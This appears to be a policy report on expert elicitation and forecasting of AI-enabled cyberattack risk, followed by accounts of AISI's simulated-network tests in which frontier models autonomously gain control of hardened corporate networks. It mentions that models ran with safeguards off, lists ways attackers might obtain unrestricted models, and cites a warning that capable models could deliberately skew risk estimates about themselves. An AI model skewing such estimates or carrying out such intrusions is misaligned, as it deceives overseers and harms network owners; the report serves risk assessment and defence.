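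Weights based on reputation are easier to obtain than weights based on performance, but they don't seem to work. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts rated one another. The ratings matched years of experience and publication records, but not performance. In another test, weights based on citations sometimes produced combined judgments that were very poorly calibrated.

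### The Australian defence study

Critics can also argue that discussion and plain averaging provide most of the benefit, in which case seed questions would not be worth the effort. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability. Application and evidence for structured elicitation protocols* (Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues) measured each step separately in a real engineering problem.

In 2017 the Australian Department of Defence wanted to know how many aircraft of one type it would lose over the fleet's life. The researchers call the aircraft the "Skua" to conceal its identity. Australia had never flown it, so the department had only foreign loss figures and needed experts to adjust them for differences in weather, crew experience and communications. Typically, the experts had to estimate how many Skuas Australia would lose to a particular cause if a foreign air force with a fleet of the same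 size had lost a given number to it.

The organisers invited 113 people, from new graduates to principal engineers, and 20 completed the exercise. They received 17 questions about the Skua and 15 seed questions by email, and had two and a half weeks to answer alone. For each question they gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, and said how confident they were that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. The analysts widened or narrowed each range to bring it to 90 per cent confidence. Following the IDEA protocol, the experts then discussed and revised their answers at one of two workshops.

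The organisers told participants not to open the sources behind the seed questions but included links to them, and some participants took the links for background reading. Others had come across the answers elsewhere. The analysts therefore had to exclude 11 of the 20 experts from the main analysis. They also dropped one seed question because it duplicated another, which left nine experts and 14 seed questions.

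Before the discussion, the typical expert's 90 per cent ranges contained the true answer for only five of the 14 seeds (36 per cent). Neither years of experience nor self-ratings predicted which experts would do better, though nine people are too few to settle that. The table shows how the combinations performed.

| | True answers inside the 90% range | Calibration score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
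| Individual experts, before discussion | 5 of 14 (typical expert) | Above 0.05 for only one expert | 0.10 at best |
| Equal weighting, before discussion | 13 of 14 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Performance weighting, before discussion | 13 of 14 | 0.66 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Equal weighting, after discussion | 13 of 14 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Performance weighting, after discussion | 13 of 14 | 0.53 or 0.66 | 0.03 to 0.22 lower than before |

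Plain averaging made by far the biggest difference. Most of the nine experts were overconfident, but their combined ranges contained the true value 93 per cent of the time. However, these ranges were about twice as wide as the typical expert's and covered nearly two thirds of the span between the panel's lowest and highest values.

Discussion helped the individual experts most. Eight of the nine became better calibrated, and their ranges typically captured two or three more true answers, but six of the nine still scored below 0.05. The equally weighted combination improved only slightly because it was already good. The discussions also produced a list of more than 200 factors that could raise or lower losses, which the department could investigate regardless of the final numbers.

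Performance weighting made the ranges narrower without losing any true answers. But after the discussion, two of the four versions of performance weighting tested did worse than equal weighting. The researchers also scored every combination on the same seed questions they had used to set the performance weights. This gives performance weighting an advantage that averaging and discussion don't get, because they don't use the seed questions to choose between experts. The study is therefore stronger evidence for asking several experts and letting them discuss their answers than for weighting them by performance.

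Hemming, Hanea and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger exercise, reported in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. They divided 58 experts into eight groups and asked them 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find at a certain reef. The answers came from later monitoring, so the experts could not look them up. The typical group scored 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.50 or 0.60 with the two versions of performance weighting that used the best cut-off. Nearly all the gain came from narrower ranges. The weights were also tested on the same questions used to set them, and the researchers warn that performance weighting is not guaranteed to improve the result. They think seed questions are most useful for checking whether a combined judgement is trustworthy, whichever weights the analyst chooses.

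### What carries over to AI and cyberattacks

Security experts are probably overconfident too. Most experts in the 49 studies were poorly calibrated, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety, and an official has no reason to expect security experts to be an exception. A confident range from one adviser is therefore likely to be too narrow. Asking five or ten people separately and averaging their distributions is an easy remedy that doesn't require seed questions.

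Experts can also be scored when the threat is an intelligent opponent. The 49 studies include panels on terrorism and political violence, and the political violence panel had 16 experts and 21 seed questions. But Colson and Cooke warn that perhaps nobody has any skill at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on people's behaviour. Attackers can abandon a method as soon as defenders prepare for it.

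All of these tests used questions about quantities that somebody had recorded. They show that a person who did well on eight such questions tends to do well on two more from the same list. An official can reasonably rely on that pattern when asking for estimates of the time between a patch and the first exploit next quarter. An official who asks the same person what an unreleased model would do inside a bank's network is inferring that the pattern still holds, and no seed question can test that inference until something similar has happened.

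Weights can also go out of date. An expert might have earned a high score on questions about how fast attackers exploited new patches in 2025. If AI has since made attackers much faster, that expert's experience is now misleading, and performance weighting may give little or no weight to the one colleague who expected the change. Equal weights would at least keep that colleague's view in the range. But if the seed questions cover the months since the change, performance weighting can favour the person who noticed it, as it did in the panel on radioactive particles when most of the experts were wrong in the same direction.

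This is another reason to use short-term forecasts as seeds, since nobody can look up the answers. The organisers need spare questions because some won't resolve in time. In the defence study, the rainfall figure for one weather station was still missing when the analysts needed it, so they used the average of nearby stations. As the answers come in, the analyst can recalculate the weights and give the official both the performance-weighted and the equally weighted combinations. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to using the equally weighted one if its calibration is acceptable.

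## What panels and forecasters have said about AI-enabled attacks

Since early 2025, researchers have asked panels of security experts to estimate numerically how much AI helps attackers. The organisers of the two most detailed studies didn't score their human experts on seed questions, which have known answers, so an official can compare the experts' answers with one another but not with known facts. Forecasting organisations have also asked experts and people with good forecasting records about AI and cybercrime, and the answers to a few of those questions are now becoming known.

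### A pilot on malware

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which experts considered a criminal group attacking an S&P 500 company. In the scenario, the group has already got in with a targeted phishing email and must now write and install malware. Professional forecasters in another study put its chance of succeeding without AI at 25 per cent. The experts estimated how much a language model would raise that chance.

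The answer depends on how good the model is. The organisers measured this with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The fastest human team's time on each puzzle gives a rough measure of its difficulty. The organisers chose five puzzles with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest puzzle the model could solve.

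Nine experts joined a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. Two left halfway, and the organisers discarded the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question. The organisers concluded from the remaining answers that the models of the time raised the group's chance to 30–35 per cent, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65 per cent.

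The organisers had divided the experts into two groups for discussion, and the second range is so wide mainly because the groups disagreed. On the fourth puzzle, the three people remaining in one group moved from 40, 55 and 60 per cent before discussion to 55, 60 and 60 after it. The two remaining in the other group moved from 32 and 35 to 33 each. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 percentage points to about 25. An official should therefore treat the final answers as closer to two judgments than five.

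The groups disagreed about what the puzzles show. The more alarmed group thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other group thought real malware development is messier than any puzzle, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. An experiment comparing attackers with and without a model might settle that disagreement, but more puzzles wouldn't.

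Discussion also seems to have corrected at least one mistake, since one participant's answer for the easiest puzzle fell from 75 per cent to 30. In the discussion, participants also asked what level of defence to assume, which the scenario didn't specify. Some may have imagined a hardened network with a security team on duty and others an ordinary office, so the pilot's figures are of little use for judging the risk to hardened systems.

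### Nine kinds of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. It described nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to the most capable states spying on governments. For each, it estimated the yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one tries per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

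To estimate the chance of success, they broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as gaining entry, moving between machines and stealing data. For each tactic an attack needs, an expert estimates the chance that it succeeds if the previous one worked. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

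Small changes compound quickly in such a model. Suppose an attack needs five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, so the whole attack works about 3 per cent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60 per cent, the attack works about 8 per cent of the time, or two and a half times as often. If AI also raises the number of attackers and the number of attacks per attacker by half each, the expected damage is 5.6 times as high as before. An expert who slightly overestimates AI's effect on each factor will therefore greatly overestimate the expected damage.

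Another critic of the method, a commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, proposed telling experts everything a model can do and asking them directly for the yearly risk, partly because benchmark scores are a poor guide to the likely impact of a model such as Mythos Preview. This would keep small errors from compounding. But if the pilot had done this, its experts would have given two very different totals, and nobody would have known that they disagreed about the puzzles.

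To get human estimates, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. They covered only one of the study's nine scenarios, in which criminals break into a small business through a flaw in its internet-facing software and demand a ransom. The experts estimated about ten items, each at five levels of AI skill. The organisers set those levels using tasks from Cybench and from BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from companies' reward schemes. As in the Australian defence study, the experts followed the IDEA protocol and gave a best guess and a range for each item at each level.

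The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and only their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Another possible reason is that the number of people who take up ransomware depends on their other options and their fear of arrest. Security experts may have no special insight into these, unlike technical questions such as whether a model can get past a login screen.

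The correct answers were not known, so Murray and colleagues could only test whether each expert's stated uncertainty was consistent with the rest of the panel. They reasoned that someone whose best guess is far from the group's average should give a wider range. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. A low correlation may indicate overconfidence, but an expert who was rightly confident when the rest of the panel was wrong would also have one.

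They also found strange individual answers. One expert's estimate for an item with AI's help was three times lower than the figure supplied for attackers without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same estimate at all five levels of AI skill, which could reflect carelessness or a real opinion that the item doesn't depend on AI. With only nine experts, one such slip can noticeably shift an average.

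### Language models as experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists. One human expert then checked its figures for implausible values. In the small-business scenario, which both kinds of panel covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human ones, but their quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

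The part of the study closest to the question of hardened systems relies on these simulated experts. Murray and colleagues compared attacks on small targets with attacks on large, probably better-defended ones to see whether AI helps the same attackers succeed against harder targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. AI led to many more successful attacks on small businesses but only modestly more on large ones. The large-business estimates came from the model, which sometimes replaced a lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetric one, lowering the average for no good reason. With the best AI of October 2025, the expected damage to large businesses was lower than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also left out any response by defenders and assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI.

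Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, came closer to using seed questions, although they scored simulated experts rather than human ones. They hid one AI agent's result on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed a language model the other agents' results and asked for the missing figure. Panels of five simulated experts, running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The panels' ranges contained the true figure in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. The test also concerned how AI agents score on puzzles, which is a very different question from how many criminals will use them.

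Lorenz and Fritz also gave the small-business questions to their simulated panels. The table shows the median answers for the highest level of AI skill. The ransom figures are from before the panels' discussion, and the others are from after it.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks tried per attacker each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
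| Average ransom, original wording | $550,000 | $750,000 | $220,000 | $575,000 |
| Average ransom, clearer wording | $550,000 | Not asked | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |

An official who used Opus would expect more than six times as many attackers as one who used GPT-5.1. The choice of specialist mattered much less. Before any discussion, different specialists on the same model typically differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same specialist typically differed by 4.8 points across models. After discussion, the specialists on one model differed by only half a point. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware pilot with five identical "superforecasters" instead of varied specialists, the average answers changed by at most 3 points, whereas the two human groups had differed by nearly 17. Five simulated specialists on one model therefore provide little more information than one.

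Using different models doesn't guarantee independent estimates either. The instructions for the ransom question listed a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the average payment, and the human panel read it that way. On each model, four of the five simulated specialists multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000. The fifth specialist on Opus started from the right figure but cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the discussion summary showed it was an outlier. With the clearer wording, all ten specialists started close to $550,000.

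This suggests that organisers could use simulated experts more modestly, to find ambiguous questions before taking up human experts' time. This would be practical because each run of the small-business questionnaire cost between $11 and $76 and took about 11 minutes. The simulated answers shouldn't count as additional testimony.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also warn that using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is circular, because any bias in how those systems judge their own abilities carries into the result. More capable models might recognise what the estimates are for and deliberately skew them. Jackson and colleagues don't rule out simulated experts, because human experts are expensive and few people know both AI and cyberattacks well. But they want much more checking against known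 answers, and they point out that policymakers may distrust a machine's estimate even when it is accurate.

Their other criticisms apply to human panels as well. Most risk models treat the items as independent, but a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Ten items form 45 pairs, and a panel can't estimate how strongly the items in each pair might be related, because there are too many. Nobody can check forecasts of catastrophic attacks against past ones, because there haven't been any. They also think researchers rely on expert judgement partly to make up for tests that don't resemble real attacks.

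These criticisms are more persuasive because some come from people who developed the method. Malcolm Murray led both elicitation studies and is one of the workshop report's three corresponding authors. The studies also share contributors, so an official shouldn't count them as separate confirmations. One of the pilot's co-authors sat on its panel, three of the pilot's named participants later co-wrote the December study, and Mario Fritz co-wrote both that study and *Scalable Delphi*.

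### Forecasts of losses and attacks

Forecasting organisations usually ask about events and statistics that will eventually become public. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its ninth round, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, included a question about the losses that cybercrime victims would report to the FBI. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the $10.3 billion reported in 2022.

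The first two rows of the table give the median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. For comparison, the last row continues the average growth rate from 2022 to 2025, about 27 per cent a year.

| Reported losses, in billions of dollars | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 25 | 35 | 46 |
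| Rapid AI progress | 31 | 50 | 70 |
| Recent growth continues | 27 | 43 | 87 |

The experts expected losses in 2031 to be about 52 per cent higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. But even with rapid progress, their median was $70 billion, which is less than losses would reach if they kept growing by 27 per cent a year. Officials therefore shouldn't read $70 billion as an alarming forecast, though the experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. They may have good reasons to expect growth to slow, since few things grow by 27 per cent a year for long.

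Many respondents expected the losses to come mainly from deception, such as faked voices, faked videos and personalised messages. A company can patch every machine it owns and still lose money when an employee believes a faked call from the chief executive. The forecasts are therefore relevant to whether attackers will cause greater losses, but they are little help in judging whether AI can break into hardened systems.

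*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 GovAI report by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, examines worms, which are malware that spreads from machine to machine by itself. The most damaging worms would need what they call an "elite exploit", which works on widely used software, takes control remotely and requires no mistake by the user. Drawing on past cases, a risk model and a small survey of security experts and forecasters, they conclude that worms could plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra damage a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits. An official would still need separate evidence on how close AI is to giving attackers that ability.

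On 19 December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), a forecasting question about whether a state would use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in any of 19 large countries before 1 July 2026. Even a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could count. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts, and the crowd's final probability was 4 per cent. No qualifying attack occurred by the deadline.

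The crowd was on the right side, but this is weak evidence of skill. A true chance of 4 per cent would have made the outcome only 1.2 times as likely as a true chance of 20 per cent. The 4 per cent was the crowd's last forecast before the question closed, when hardly any time remained for an attack. An official deciding what to do in December would have needed the forecasts from December.

A "No" on this question could mean that states carried out no such attacks, or that they carried out some without anyone noticing the AI or naming the state. Attacks by ordinary criminals didn't count, and neither did spying unless it disrupted something. The period ended before OpenAI released Astra and while Mythos Preview was available only to chosen organisations, so the result is weak evidence of what happens once attackers can get such models.

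### How well forecasters have judged AI progress

The institute has better evidence of forecasting skill from an earlier exercise. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known.

Both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI did better than expected on three academic benchmarks and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given these four results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent.

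Both groups greatly overestimated progress in two other technologies, making hydrogen with renewable electricity and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. An official therefore has some reason to adjust forecasts of AI capabilities upwards, but not to assume that forecasters are always too cautious.

Across all 38 questions, specialists answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, and assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the assumption that the trend would continue. This is a good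 reason to compare the panel's cybercrime forecasts with a continuation of the current trend.

The tournament also shows a limit of seed questions. People who did well on the short-term questions did not favour any particular view of the long-term risks, so their records did not help identify which view was right.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar underestimate of AI in biology. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. Most didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025.

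The survey was still useful because it also asked how the risk would change if AI matched the virologists. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached that level. Once o3 had reached it, the higher estimate applied. Nobody can yet check whether 1.5 per cent is right, but the experts' mistake about timing doesn't invalidate it.

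Experts on the cyber panels likewise estimated the effects of a given level of AI skill, and an official can use later tests to see which level applies. The estimates for the best AI of October 2025 are out of date, but those for a model that can solve every benchmark task may still be useful. The experts did not consider a model that can do much more than that.

### The National Academies' consultation

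In June 2026, two days after the Five Eyes warning, the US National Academies announced a short report on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarises the report's main conclusion that AI is likely to favour attackers in the near term by reducing the time, expertise and effort that attacks require. With enough investment, the advantage could later shift to defenders. Restricting access to the strongest models may give defenders more time, but security will eventually depend more on building resilient systems, because the same capabilities will spread worldwide.

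*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) carries the National Academies' name, but three people wrote it, not a large committee. The Academies administered the review and editing, while the three are solely responsible for the content. Giovanni Vigna directs an institute on AI and cyber threats, Paul England was a senior engineer at Microsoft Research, and Nadya Bliss runs a national security institute at Arizona State University. An official should treat the report as the work of three informed people, checked by reviewers, and not as the settled view of American science.

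The three may have agreed, or they may have settled on a sentence that each understood differently. "Near term" could mean one year to one author and five to another. Such wording can hide large disagreements. In the malware pilot, all five remaining experts could have signed a statement that AI able to solve the fourth puzzle would help criminals write malware. But two of them thought it would raise the chance of success from 25 to 33 per cent, while the other three thought it would raise it to between 55 and 60. A government might do nothing about the smaller increase but restrict a product because of the larger one.

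Surveys that ask respondents to rank threats show what worries them most, but again not how likely they think a serious attack is. In IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), for example, 72 per cent of respondents put adversaries' misuse of AI among the top three threats to US national security.

Bliss and her co-authors can explain in prose why attackers gain first and what might reverse that, and readers can't get that from a median estimate of 30 attackers. Numbers can also look more exact than the knowledge behind them. Prose and numbers work well together, and in both elicitation studies the organisers asked the experts to write down reasons for their estimates.

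The main advantage of numerical forecasts is that events can show them to be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If losses then barely change from year to year, something in the model was clearly wrong, whereas an expert who had predicted that losses would rise "significantly" could still claim to have been right.

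## Tests of AI models in simulated networks

Testers can build a network and let a model attack it, while forecasters can only estimate what the model would do inside a company's network. AISI ran a series of these tests between April and December 2026 and made its networks harder as the models improved, so an official can treat the tests as one continuing experiment.

### Two weakly defended networks

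AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time. But each challenge tests a specific skill, while a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines, and failing at one step may stop the whole attack.

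To test longer attacks, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps. Mythos Preview achieved this in three of ten attempts. It started each attempt with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens. According to AISI, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. With so few attempts, the average number of steps is more informative than the number of takeovers, because it also includes progress made in failed attempts.

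In April, Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test provided little evidence of how it would handle the equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

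The rise from three takeovers to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would come out ahead by at least this much by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

### The trend in task length

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks models can complete alone. It labels each task in a set of self-contained challenges with the time a human expert would need. It then runs the model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and uses the success rates to estimate the length of task the model could complete with an 80 per cent success rate. AISI put this "time horizon" at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

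In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 a year at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. Growing from 16 minutes to eight hours would take more than three years at the slower rate and just under two at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models marked a new, faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit, so testers couldn't use them to find the task length at which it starts to fail.

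The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that tests models on software tasks. Because METR uses different tasks, its results support the estimate better than a second analysis of AISI's own data would. A weakness of the estimate is that AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses of how long the rest would take.

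The trend helps officials judge how quickly a test result goes out of date. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models' time horizon would be about 2.4 times as long six months after a test. But the trend comes from challenges without defenders, and AISI says it doesn't show how these abilities would "translate against defended, real-world systems".

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the range in AISI's December report, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. Zorz reports that the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research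 section, but gave them no instructions on how to do it.

AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in the earlier ranges, but it left none in Zero Energy. This removes one reason to doubt a success there, which is that the model might simply have recognised the sort of weakness test designers tend to plant.

AISI tested three OpenAI models. The table gives the results reported in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

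| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in Constantin's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long.

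AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Some reports contrasted the five months with the five hours. As Thesis9 points out, that compares the time spent building a network with the time spent breaking into it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

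AISI also says that both Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

### How hard the test was

A mistake in the router's settings gave the models more access than AISI intended. Zorz says the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if they already had a foothold in the network. The test therefore doesn't show that the models can break into a hardened network from outside.

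The mistake affects the comparison with The Last Ones less, because AISI also started the models inside the network there. It also doesn't make the test unrealistic, since many real attackers first get in with a stolen password. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the mistake didn't make the range easy. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Zero Energy was also less hardened than it could have been. According to Zorz, AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also had only the patches available before September 2026, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A company that followed the NCSC's advice to patch within hours would have been at least two months more up to date. An official should ask AISI how many of the successful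 runs would have failed with those protections on and the later patches installed. If all of them would have, the result is much weaker evidence about hardened systems.

A bigger limitation is that there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts or disconnect machines. AISI had said in April that its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy had neither. AISI therefore still can't say how a model would do against defenders who respond. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give a real security team time to act if it noticed the attack early enough.

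Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access or human help, and Zorz notes that a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. The network's small size could have made the task harder or easier. Thesis9 observes that a network with no cloud systems or real users gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than they did in the test. That is reasonable as a statement about the models' skill, but the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, which might have the security teams, patches and protections that Zero Energy lacked.

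### Safeguards and access

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, but most users can't get the models in that form. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told the Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version of Astra, and that the model launched with tighter safeguards. Thesis9 adds that only approved security users, whom OpenAI continues to monitor, can use a version with fewer refusals.

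So to repeat the result, an attacker would have to defeat the safeguards, get approved access, steal the model or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. The test does not measure how easy any of these would be.

### What the result supports

Zero Energy is strong evidence that models can carry an intrusion through a largely hardened network, from a foothold to control. It gives weaker support to the claims about finding and exploiting software flaws. The models found routes that nobody had planned, but such routes can come from misconfigurations rather than software flaws. The result provides no evidence on whether models can beat defenders who respond, or whether attackers will cause greater losses.

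AISI says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The range tests only one of OpenAI's two conditions for that rating, the one about new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The models devised their own attacks, but on one network and with a narrow objective. The other condition requires exploits for many real critical systems, which a simulation of a single company could not test.

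Another evaluation of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict AISI's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently identify and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, and could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems". But Irregular saw no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets", whereas AISI reported that every attempt against its hardened network succeeded.

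Both findings could be correct if the two evaluators mean different things by "hardened". AISI's network had some protections turned off and some patches missing, and a foothold inside a network can give an attacker routes that wouldn't exist in an attack on a single well-protected system. Officials should ask both evaluators which protections were running. Until they answer, officials can more safely say that GPT-6 Astra beat one hardened network than that it beats hardened systems in general.

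Irregular also scored the model on individual skills.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The older model was already good at network attacks, yet it never solved Zero Energy. Small differences in skill can matter a lot in a long attack. If a model gets one try at each of 32 steps and succeeds at each step 94 per cent of the time, it will complete about 14 per cent of its attacks. At 99 per cent, it will complete about 72 per cent. Real models can retry, and Irregular's challenges are not the steps of AISI's range, so these figures only illustrate the effect. But they show why an official shouldn't assume that two models with similar benchmark scores are equally dangerous.

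The evasion scores matter most for actively defended systems. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at breaking in but hardly any better at avoiding detection. Its success in an unmonitored network is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against a security team. Irregular's scores don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be better at avoiding detection.

### The NCSC's response

In a post by Peter Haigh on the day AISI published its results, the NCSC called them "a significant step up in cyber capability" but, as KBY Technologies reports, warned against reading them as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government-backed security standards Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework,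 and that such attacks would probably be detectable.

This judgment is more careful than the post's title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, might suggest. But "a proportion" could mean 2 per cent of networks or 60 per cent. A minister could ask the NCSC to give the proportion as a range, in the form Cooke's experts use, and to estimate the share of networks where somebody would notice the attack in time to stop it.

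The NCSC's view adds knowledge of how well British organisations protect themselves, which AISI's test didn't measure. It doesn't independently confirm AISI's result, because the NCSC helped review the range and was responding to AISI's findings.

KBY Technologies says that, based on AISI's reporting, open-weight models are four to six months behind the strongest models. It also says the NCSC expects them to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. With a four-to-six-month lag, open-weight models would match GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, between January and early March. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it without the developer's monitoring, so limits on access to OpenAI's models may not delay attackers for long.

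In line with that timetable, the NCSC told organisations that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and that they should replace or disconnect internet-facing systems they can't scan, patch or monitor. These steps would help organisations even if Zero Energy turned out to be easier than a real network.

### Adding a defender

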